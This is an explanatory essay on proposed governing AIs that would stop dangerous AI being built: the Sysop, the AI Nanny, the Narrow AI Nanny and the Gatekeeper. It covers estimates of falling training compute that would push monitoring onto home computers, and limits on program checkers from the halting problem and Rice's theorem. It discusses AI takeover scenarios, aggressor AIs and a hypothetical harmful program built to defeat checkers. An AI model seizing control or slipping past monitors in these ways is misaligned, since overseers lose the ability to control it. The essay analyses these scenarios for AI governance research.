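# How a governing AI could stop humans from creating dangerous AI, and why enforcement leads to monitoring computation

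## What a governing AI is, and why it would forbid other AIs

A governing AI is an AI with the authority and power to enforce rules on people and other AIs. Nobody has built one. Writers on the risks of AI have sketched such systems since at least 2001, mostly out of concern that someone will eventually build an AI able to cause a catastrophe or take control from humans. Such a dangerous AI might cause harm while pursuing its own goals or its user's, and people disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as dangerous. The sketches differ widely, but in each, the governing AI has some power to stop others from creating a dangerous AI.

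Even a powerful AI that reliably protects people would need the power to forbid other AIs, because its good behaviour does not carry over to the next AI that somebody builds. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local safety measures, which affect one AI, from global ones, which affect every AI that anyone might build. Giving an AI good aims or confining it is a local measure, as are most published proposals. A local measure can become global if an international agreement spreads it, or if the first AI built on it becomes the only global power and keeps others from appearing, as a governing AI would.

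### Why one bad AI could be enough

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early argument for forbidding other AIs. He imagined a future in which each new AI that passes the human level founds its own community, so that everybody can choose which definition of good behaviour to live under. He then considered the AIs one at a time. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an evil aggressor, and it destroys everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind the defences of another superintelligence.

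Suppose each new AI has the same small chance *p* of being an aggressor, independently of the others. The chance that *n* AIs include no aggressor is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, this chance is about 37% after a hundred AIs and below 1% after five hundred. Better safety research lowers *p*, so an aggressor would probably take longer to appear. If builders learn from one another fast enough, *p* may fall so steeply that the chance of never creating an aggressor stays well above zero. A ban on new AIs limits *n* instead.

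The argument also assumes that a single aggressor can win. Yudkowsky thought that either attack or defence could prove stronger at the limit of technology, but he recommended that designers plan for the case in which one hostile AI among millions can do severe damage. He saw a different problem if defence is stronger, because a ruler behind perfect defences could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop him. In both cases he favoured one system underneath all the communities. Anyone who wants to survive has a reason to care about the aggressor, but the fear of torture is a reason only for people who think that outsiders owe something to the victims.

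A protective AI could perhaps defend only its own people and let the rest of the world build what it likes. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), an online forum post, describes Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them) as an offensive approach to security, in which the AI takes over the world instead of guarding part of it. Defence has a discouraging record, and even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs written for security, have had flaws that opened holes in the systems running them. A flawless defence would not settle the matter either, since a hostile AI might get the person inside to replace his own goals with the AI's.

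Some people who accept the worry consider alternatives to a ban. Turchin and colleagues report Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive first AI, which prevents other AIs from being created, and a reactive one, which allows them but limits how dangerous they can become. They also discuss a network of many AIs whose combined intelligence exceeds that of any rogue AI, so that together they can restrain it. Most of the designs below are proactive.

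### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some superintelligences could be much more capable than others.

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker at the highest level in the world. According to Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or stop. Bostrom even counts a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another, if it coordinates behaviour across the whole society. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

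In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and his first example is an arms race. This is why the concept often comes up in discussions of AI. Laboratories or states may all prefer a slower race, yet each may keep racing for fear that the others will. A decision-maker above them all could stop the race, and one with a decisive lead in technology could use it to prevent anybody from catching up. Such a decision-maker need not be conspicuous, and Bostrom describes a machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

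A governing AI and a singleton are therefore different things, though one system may be both. If an AI enforced rules for a state that held supreme power, the state would be the singleton and the AI would be its tool.

*Compute* is computing power, measured either as a stock of chips or as the amount of calculation they perform. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training* produces an AI model from data, and *inference* is running the finished model. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A ban can cover training, inference or both, but a ban on training alone doesn't stop people from running a finished model that they have already copied.

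*Verification* means checking whether a party follows a rule, and *enforcement* means making it do so. For example, a speed camera checks whether drivers keep to the limit, and fines are used to enforce it. If a device in the engine prevents the car from exceeding the limit, there is very little left to verify. The proposals for a governing AI include both detecting and punishing violations and preventing them directly.

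### An enforcer underneath everything

Yudkowsky's own design, the Sysop (short for "system operator"), resembles the device in the engine. It would be a superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected one AI, designed to improve itself, to become superintelligent very quickly. That AI would hold nearly absolute physical power over the world, whether or not it used that power. If it was Friendly, it would guide humanity through the change and then create the Sysop or turn itself into one.

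A program on an ordinary computer has to send a request to the operating system to access memory or write to the disk, and the operating system either carries out the request or returns an error. The set of requests available to programs is called the application programming interface, or API. In the Sysop scenario, people and AIs would act on the physical world through the same kind of interface. Each person would have a protected region, and the API would contain no way to kill, harm or alter somebody without that person's permission. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who can do as he pleases with the matter he controls until he tries to make it into a laser aimed at your house, and then gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but his point was that a system can be all-powerful without meddling.

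The Sysop would fulfil other requests, including a person's request to become superintelligent. It would refuse to kill someone else, to hand over more than a person's share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload someone (move a mind onto a computer) against their will. Yudkowsky also suggested requiring anyone who creates a new mind to give it a minimum allotment of matter, energy or computing power, so that people couldn't make themselves poor by copying themselves too many times. The Sysop therefore allows superintelligence itself but prohibits certain acts, which a superintelligence running on top of it has no means of committing.

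Communities could still live under their own rules, as virtual operating systems running above the real one. If someone tried to build one that allowed people to create and abuse another conscious being, the underlying system would intervene. The design is closer to surveillance on Earth, where Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to maintain an unobtrusive presence for people who preferred to remain biological. That presence would be enough to ensure that nobody there founded a torture community or made an AI capable of suffering, even on a home computer.

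### An enforcer that watches

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted Yudkowsky's plan. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he wrote that nobody had any idea how to build an AI that would stay friendly while improving itself to massively superhuman intelligence. He proposed a less capable AI that would keep the planet under control while people worked on the problem. He published a journal version of the proposal in 2012.

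Goertzel's case has five premises. First, halting the advance of technology is impractical. Second, as technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, humans will be less and less able to monitor what others develop and to head off the radically dangerous parts. Fourth, a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good Singularity (the transition to greater-than-human intelligence). Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel regards the first four as likely but uncertain factual claims and the fifth as a value judgement. The third explains why he wants an AI rather than a better regulator, since he thought government agencies were already too slow.

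The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level. It would have connections to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a very large number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. Its architecture would contain an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would serve them best. Goertzel's list of those goals runs as follows:

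- a strong inhibition against changing its own preprogrammed goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapid changes to its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity of goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
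- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
- a mandate to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misreading its goals.

The ban on other AIs falls under the mandate against threatening technologies, which does not mention AI and could also cover a weapon or an engineered organism. Goertzel offered the list as a rough description of a class of systems and did not claim that a real Nanny would have exactly these features. He also accepted that somebody would have to put it in charge. Either one party would install it without permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011.

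In *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated manuscript, Alexey Turchin proposes keeping the surveillance without the superhuman mind. He objects that Goertzel's machine is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He sees a contradiction in that advanced AI must exist, because only AI-powered control can stop other people from building it, and must not exist, because nobody knows how to make it safe. He proposes resolving this with narrow AI, which lacks general intelligence but outperforms humans within limited fields or draws its strength from large amounts of data.

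In Turchin's plan, some actor gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI, uses it to take over the world, builds a global surveillance system that he calls AI Police, and then either bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it proceed slowly along a safe path. Turchin thinks this would most likely start in an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, and names the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government. Such a service has money, data and secret technology. It may also be able to know that it is ahead, which Turchin considers essential. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but vague Soviet claims in 1947 left it unsure of how much. British codebreakers in the Second World War, by contrast, could infer their lead because the Axis powers kept using codes that Britain could read.

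An AI that gives its owner better information about everyone else can turn directly into AI Police, but one that excels at nuclear strategy cannot, so its owner would have to invent the policing quickly. The AI Police would identify the researchers and companies able to do forbidden work and install monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of that work. It would also look for early signs of danger, much as police in New Orleans used Palantir software to pick out potential criminals from their social network activity. Turchin describes this as what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots.

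He presents the plan as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational actor, but does not recommend it. He says carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral, since it could mean starting a war against the whole world. He would prefer a peacefully created United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, though he adds that the committee would still need the AI Police.

### An enforcer with a single rule

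The physicist Max Tegmark described a much more restrained enforcer in Gatekeeper, one of twelve scenarios for the world after advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found. In Gatekeeper, people create a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as necessary. It has no mandate to cure diseases or end scarcity. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere in this scenario, and cyborgs exist.

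Even this modest rule leaves technological progress "forever stymied" in this scenario. Discoveries that only a second superintelligence could make are never made unless the Gatekeeper provides them, and its goal doesn't include doing so.

In another scenario, Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The scenario called 1984 is at the other extreme. Humans run a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research, which permanently stops progress towards superintelligence without a governing AI. Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny is close to 1984, but software does most of the surveillance.

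### Where the designs differ

| Design | What it forbids | How it notices violations | How capable the enforcer is | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Harming or altering others without consent; taking more than one's share | A forbidden request simply fails | Superintelligence in control of matter itself | When the reasons for it no longer hold |
| AI Nanny | Any technology that threatens its other goals | Worldwide surveillance, online and physical | Somewhat above the human level | Within 200 years |
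| Narrow AI Nanny | Unauthorised advanced AI, along with biological and nuclear threats | Monitoring of research centres; prediction from data | Narrow AI in the hands of a state | Never, or by slow and safe steps |
| Gatekeeper | Another superintelligence | Unspecified in Conn's summary | Superintelligence | Never |

The Sysop differs from the rest in how it notices violations. It grants or refuses each physical act, so it doesn't need to work out afterwards who did what, but it must already control the matter involved. An enforcer that watches can begin with cameras, network taps and inspectors, but it then has to recognise a forbidden project among many permitted ones early enough to stop it. Critics asked Goertzel how the Nanny would spot a new technology smarter than itself. He replied that it would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to a highly intelligent person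 supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. Turchin can't give the same answer, because his AI Police is smarter than its suspects only within limited fields and must make up the difference with data.

"Somewhat above the human level" can also cover a larger gap than it suggests. Goertzel explains it as roughly the distance between humans and apes. Yudkowsky's glossary to *Creating Friendly AI* uses nearly the same comparison, between humans and chimpanzees, to illustrate *strong* superintelligence. By that older standard, Goertzel's mild Nanny is a superintelligence, as Turchin says. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of enforcer, from lowest to highest: a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving systems; an AI that a large international project builds from neural networks and very extensive data; a police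 force made up of many narrow AIs; and Goertzel's Nanny. A weaker enforcer is easier for people to control but less able to control research. Turchin and colleagues hope for a workable point in between, though it is disputed whether an enforcer at any of these levels could be safe.

The proposals differ on when the ban would end. Yudkowsky would no longer have a reason to want a Sysop if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the torture community was a real problem, or that a Sysop would not help. He left that judgement to the Friendly AI, not to its programmers. Goertzel set a limit of 200 years, though he called the figure somewhat arbitrary. *Nanny AI* (TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, says the delay might last for a fixed time, until certain conditions are met, or for ever. Goertzel's fifth premise rules out a permanent restraint.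 His Nanny must step down in favour of an AI more intelligent than itself, so it must let somebody build one within those 200 years.

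## Why a ban on dangerous AI reaches ordinary computers

Turchin's AI Police would put monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of forbidden work. The number of such places depends largely on how much compute the work needs, and the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling for more than a decade. If it keeps falling, the places to monitor will expand from a few laboratories to universities, small companies and eventually people's homes.

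Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give this argument in a few lines, while explaining why their draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI is software that runs on general-purpose hardware.
2. One success anywhere is enough for a catastrophe.
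3. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year.
4. Hardware spreads and improves, so ordinary people own more compute each year.

If all four hold, the computing power needed to produce a dangerous AI keeps falling while home computers keep getting more powerful, and at some point a home computer is enough. An enforcer that must prevent every success then has to monitor consumer devices. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

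### General-purpose hardware and a single success

Developers train today's large models on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000. A home computer can do the same arithmetic, but much more slowly. With enough memory, it could produce the same model, though at present this might take many thousands of years.

Gaming computers are also connected too slowly for a large training run, which uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A government could preserve this limit by requiring manufacturers to leave fast connections out of chips for the public. That would help only while dangerous AI needs many chips, so it would delay the need to monitor ordinary computers but not remove it. Dangerous AI might also come from something other than deep learning, the method behind all current large models. Scher and colleagues think alternative methods would probably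 use far less compute, in which case monitoring only large clusters would miss them from the start.

The argument so far concerns building a dangerous AI. Once one exists, the first premise is much easier to satisfy, because running a copy takes far less compute than training the original did. An enforcer would then have to watch every machine able to run it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains such a model.

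The second premise determines how thorough monitoring has to be. Police forces tolerate some burglary, and tax offices audit only a sample of returns, because a few missed cases do limited harm. If a single missed AI could destroy everyone, as in Yudkowsky's story of the aggressor, checking a sample would not be enough. But if a rogue AI on a home computer could do only local damage, governments could leave home computers unmonitored and treat the damage like other crime. Whether the second premise holds depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves.

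### How fast the requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. For the years 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from the results of more than 200 language models on standard collections of text. They started from a known relationship between the size of a model and its errors:

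L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and the remaining letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors assume that each year of progress multiplies *N* and *D* by fixed factors, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it really was. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly reduction in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold fall each year.

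This figure describes the past, and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training, which have become much more important since 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists it alongside two similar estimates, one of about 3x a year and one of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called his number a guess.

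Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and tests of ability in place of text prediction. The lead author works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The team put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

C = k log F + b

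The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. If *b* goes up by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained several sizes by the same recipe within each generation. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

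This answer is sensitive to small changes in *k*. The second Llama generation alone gives 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The full range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x. When the team followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9x. They excluded distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones.

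In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first-named author, estimated how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody already has. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he fitted a line to the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by 16x a year on the median line, and by about 60x on a weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement.

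The individual lines range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, and some are based on only two or three models. One reader objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because they were trained wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16x and 44x, and the reader withdrew the objection. One remaining objection is that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Another is that newer models use more compute at inference, so a fall in training compute can overstate the saving. Scher forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2x and 200x.

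The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer following a leader can distil the leader's model, copy published methods, and know from the start that the goal is reachable, so catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. The relevant rate for a ban therefore depends on when the ban begins. If it takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous AI, there is no dangerous model to distil, and the slower rates of 3x to 9x are a better guide. If a few licensed laboratories already have such models, or if one has leaked, outsiders are catching up and 16x is more plausible. If the ban permits models just below the dangerous level, the rate would fall somewhere in between, because outsiders could still distil those models.

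Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and settles on about 10x a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The author says he might give a different estimate on another day. The paper attributes much of the gain to better training data, including data generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher with 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but someone who downloads a teacher for free doesn't need to supply that compute.

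### Whether small machines benefit as much

It may be a mistake to assume a single rate of algorithmic progress for machines of all sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new components and measured how much compute each change saved. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.9 compared with an LSTM, a design that was common before 2017. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested gave a total below 100x for 2012 to 2023, while the earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000x.

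Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing savings when they compared designs at different scales. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, over an LSTM grows with the size of the training run. It was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one, and by extrapolation it reaches several hundredfold at 2023 levels of training compute. So a large part of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been very few inventions whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20x, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

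This makes the past rate an unreliable guide to the future. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but shows a constant 2x advantage when measured against a plain transformer. The threefold yearly fall may partly reflect a gain that the field has already made and may not repeat.

This result doesn't mean a ban can ignore home computers, though. Runs of 10^16 FLOP are a hundred million times smaller than the 10^24 FLOP that treaty drafters worry about. From the same experiments, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP. That is slower than 3x, but it would still bring a 16-chip limit down to one chip in three and a half years. The experiments also used models of at most 29 million parameters, so conclusions about large runs extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.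 The innovations tested go up to only 2023 and don't include improvements after pre-training. These results weaken the third premise and make the trend it describes look less regular, but the premise is still likely enough to plan for.

Irregular progress may be even harder for an enforcer to handle than fast progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by 7.2x (95% confidence interval 3.3x to 45.7x), equal to nearly two years of average progress. If inspectors had set the largest safe cluster at 16 chips, another invention of that size would reduce the safe size to about two. Inspectors could lower the limit on a schedule if the compute needed fell steadily. After a sudden drop, the limit could be too high before they had heard of the invention, and the inventor might be the only person who knew.

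### A worked example

The fourth premise is that training an AI to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys in the chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better hardware and better methods together cut the cost of training a program to label a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

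Governments could probably do more about this premise than the others, since few companies make advanced chips and states could stop shops from selling the best ones. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because even if home computers never improved again, the third premise alone implies that existing ones would eventually become dangerous.

The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that both limits are exactly right today, so that anything smaller is safe. If the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls by a factor *r* each year, a limit has to fall from *S* to *s* within ln(*S*/*s*)/ln(*r*) years. The last column also accounts for falling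 hardware prices, and shows how long it takes until a very good home computer, at $5,000, can do what $500,000 of hardware can do now.

| Yearly fall in compute | Where the rate comes from | From 16 chips to 1 | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From $500,000 to $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
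| 10x | Epoch AI | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median for catch-up | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

Once the safe limit has fallen to 10^22 FLOP, one person with a single chip can exceed it. An H100 working at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in under eight months.

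The example assumes that the rate is constant and the same for one chip as for a data centre, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. It treats compute as the only obstacle, though a lone builder may also lack data, skill or memory. It also assumes that the starting limit is right. Scher and colleagues say they chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous.

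Even a large error in the starting point would delay the conclusion by only a few years. If the largest safe cluster today were 1,600 chips, a hundred times the treaty's figure, the safe size would fall to that figure in 4.2 years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or in 1.7 years if it shrank by a factor of 16. The conclusion fails only if the decline stops or somebody makes the resulting small systems harmless.

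### Whether the decline stops by itself

Methods cannot improve forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. If the minimum for creating dangerous AI were well above what a home computer can do, the enforcer could leave home computers alone, even if methods kept improving until they reached that minimum.

The human brain makes it hard to count on this. It weighs a little over a kilogram and runs on about 20 watts, so from birth to the age of twenty it uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours. An H100 chip drawing its full 700 watts would use that much in seven months. Human-level intelligence, including twenty years of learning, is evidently physically possible with no more energy than a single chip can use in that time.

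Nobody knows whether an engineer could do the same with silicon. A brain does not work like a digital chip, so its energy use can't be converted neatly into FLOP. A newborn brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and developers may have to use computation to replace that search. The comparison shows that physics does not require intelligence to use more computation than a home computer can provide. If dangerous AI does require more, the reason must be the limits of chips or of human ingenuity. The comparison doesn't show how long engineers would need to approach the brain's efficiency, which might be ten years or several centuries.

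### Whether defenders can stay ahead

If small rogue systems are bound to appear, larger systems might be able to contain them. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that occur as a dollar buys more compute and each unit of compute yields more performance. A given level of performance becomes cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget yields higher performance (the performance effect). People with little money gain capabilities they couldn't afford before, but large investors gain more advanced ones. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few large developers, who could use their better models to prepare, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

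Assume that a large developer has a thousand times as much compute as a small group and that both use equally good methods. The developer reaches a given capability about 6.3 years earlier if the compute needed for it falls by a factor of 3 each year, 3.9 years earlier if it falls by a factor of 6, and 2.5 years earlier if it falls by a factor of 16. The lead would be longer if the developer had better methods and kept them secret, but theft or publication of the finished model would end it at once.

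Pilz and colleagues describe two cases in which a lead in AI may not help much. The first is where attack is far easier than defence. Biotechnology is their possible example, since a better model does not necessarily protect people from a pathogen that a worse model helped to design. The second is where performance has a ceiling. Once the leader is close to it, extra compute barely improves performance and everyone else catches up. Scher and colleagues add that a defence that eventually succeeds can still come too late, because an AI able to attack computer networks may arrive before anyone has secured them. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Because this is a judgement about technologies that have not been invented, it is hard to see what evidence could settle it in advance.

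A ban weakens this reply because it limits the defenders too. If a treaty forbids everyone to train above 10^24 FLOP, large developers can't use their money to move further ahead, while anyone below the limit can keep approaching it. The defenders keep their lead only if the rule exempts them, allowing them an AI stronger than the ones it guards against, as with Goertzel's Nanny or the network of AIs that Turchin and colleagues discuss. People who favour an equal limit for all therefore can't rely on the defender's advantage for long.

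### Whether a research ban could halt it

The compute requirement falls because people find better methods, so a government could try to stop them from looking. A limit on compute might prevent some of these discoveries by itself. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some inventions show their worth only in large experiments, so researchers without large clusters may never notice them. In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, another forum post, one commenter argues that most past advances would not have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because they came from trial and error that people could afford only as prices fell. The same discussion includes the concession that hardware restrictions will eventually not be enough.

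However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, a limit on compute would leave an important source of progress unrestricted. Stopping the decline, rather than just slowing it, probably requires restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues propose this, though they say they are not happy about it.

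Restricting research requires a different kind of surveillance. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a building uses, but a method can exist in a notebook or a conversation. Scher and colleagues would check compliance by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence, and would have inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that remain legal. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Far more people own home computers, which is the best argument for monitoring researchers instead. But these researchers would have to accept questions about what they are working on and whom they talk to, possibly for decades, and their colleagues would be encouraged to report them.

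The number of people able to do this research may not stay small. It is small because the research is difficult, and an AI that could do the research would let many more people take part, including people who had never appeared on any list of experts. Enforcers would also have to find a new method before its author shared it, because one published method could lower the safe cluster size everywhere, and no authority could take it back from the people who had read it.

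## Whether a monitor can tell a dangerous program from a harmless one

Even if the enforcer can read every program on every computer before it runs, it still has to decide which ones to stop. If one missed AI could cause a catastrophe, the enforcer needs a checker (a program that reads other programs and classifies them as dangerous or harmless) that never clears a dangerous program. The checker must also leave harmless programs alone, or people will be unable to use their computers. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no checker can do both for every possible program. The enforcer can relax these requirements in several ways, each with its own drawback.

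### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs never do, because they repeat the same steps forever or search for something that doesn't exist. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. If you run the program and it finishes, you know that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, it might finish tomorrow or never.

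Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually halt or run forever. If a checker could always answer correctly, somebody could write a program that runs a copy of the checker to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a checker that is always correct can't exist.

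In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result by proving that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem applies to the property of never harming anyone, because this is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

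### A program that does harm only if it finishes

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes an ideal checker, Harm(R, D), which reports whether running program R on input D would harm humans. A second program, Control(R, D), blocks R if Harm reports danger and otherwise lets it run. If Harm always worked, Control could contain any AI.

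They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. It carries out an explicit operation that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T finishes, so it is harmful exactly when T halts on I. If Harm could judge HaltHarm correctly for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no checker can always finish and always be right about harm.

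Even a short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. To be certain that the program is safe, a checker would have to prove it, which mathematicians have been trying to do since the eighteenth century.

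Pérez-Acle also points out that a checker can detect any violation of a simple prohibition by running the program in isolation for long enough. But no checker can recognize every program that obeys the rule, because a program that has not broken it so far might still do so at the next step.

### What the theorem leaves open

Some press coverage treated the result as proof that safe AI is impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

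Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. They reject restricted programs because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as input. CSER replies that builders could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

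CSER's side of this argument is stronger when a builder wants to make his own AI safe, because he can choose a design he can analyse. An enforcer has less choice. It receives programs from everyone, including people trying to get past it, so those programs may be arbitrary. However, it can refuse a program without knowing whether the program is dangerous, an option the theorem leaves out.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot clear

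An allowlist permits approved programs or methods and forbids everything else. The Linux operating system already applies this idea to eBPF programs, which are small extensions to its core. The eBPF verifier admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe. This is tolerable because few people write such extensions, and those whose extensions are rejected can usually rewrite them in a form the verifier accepts.

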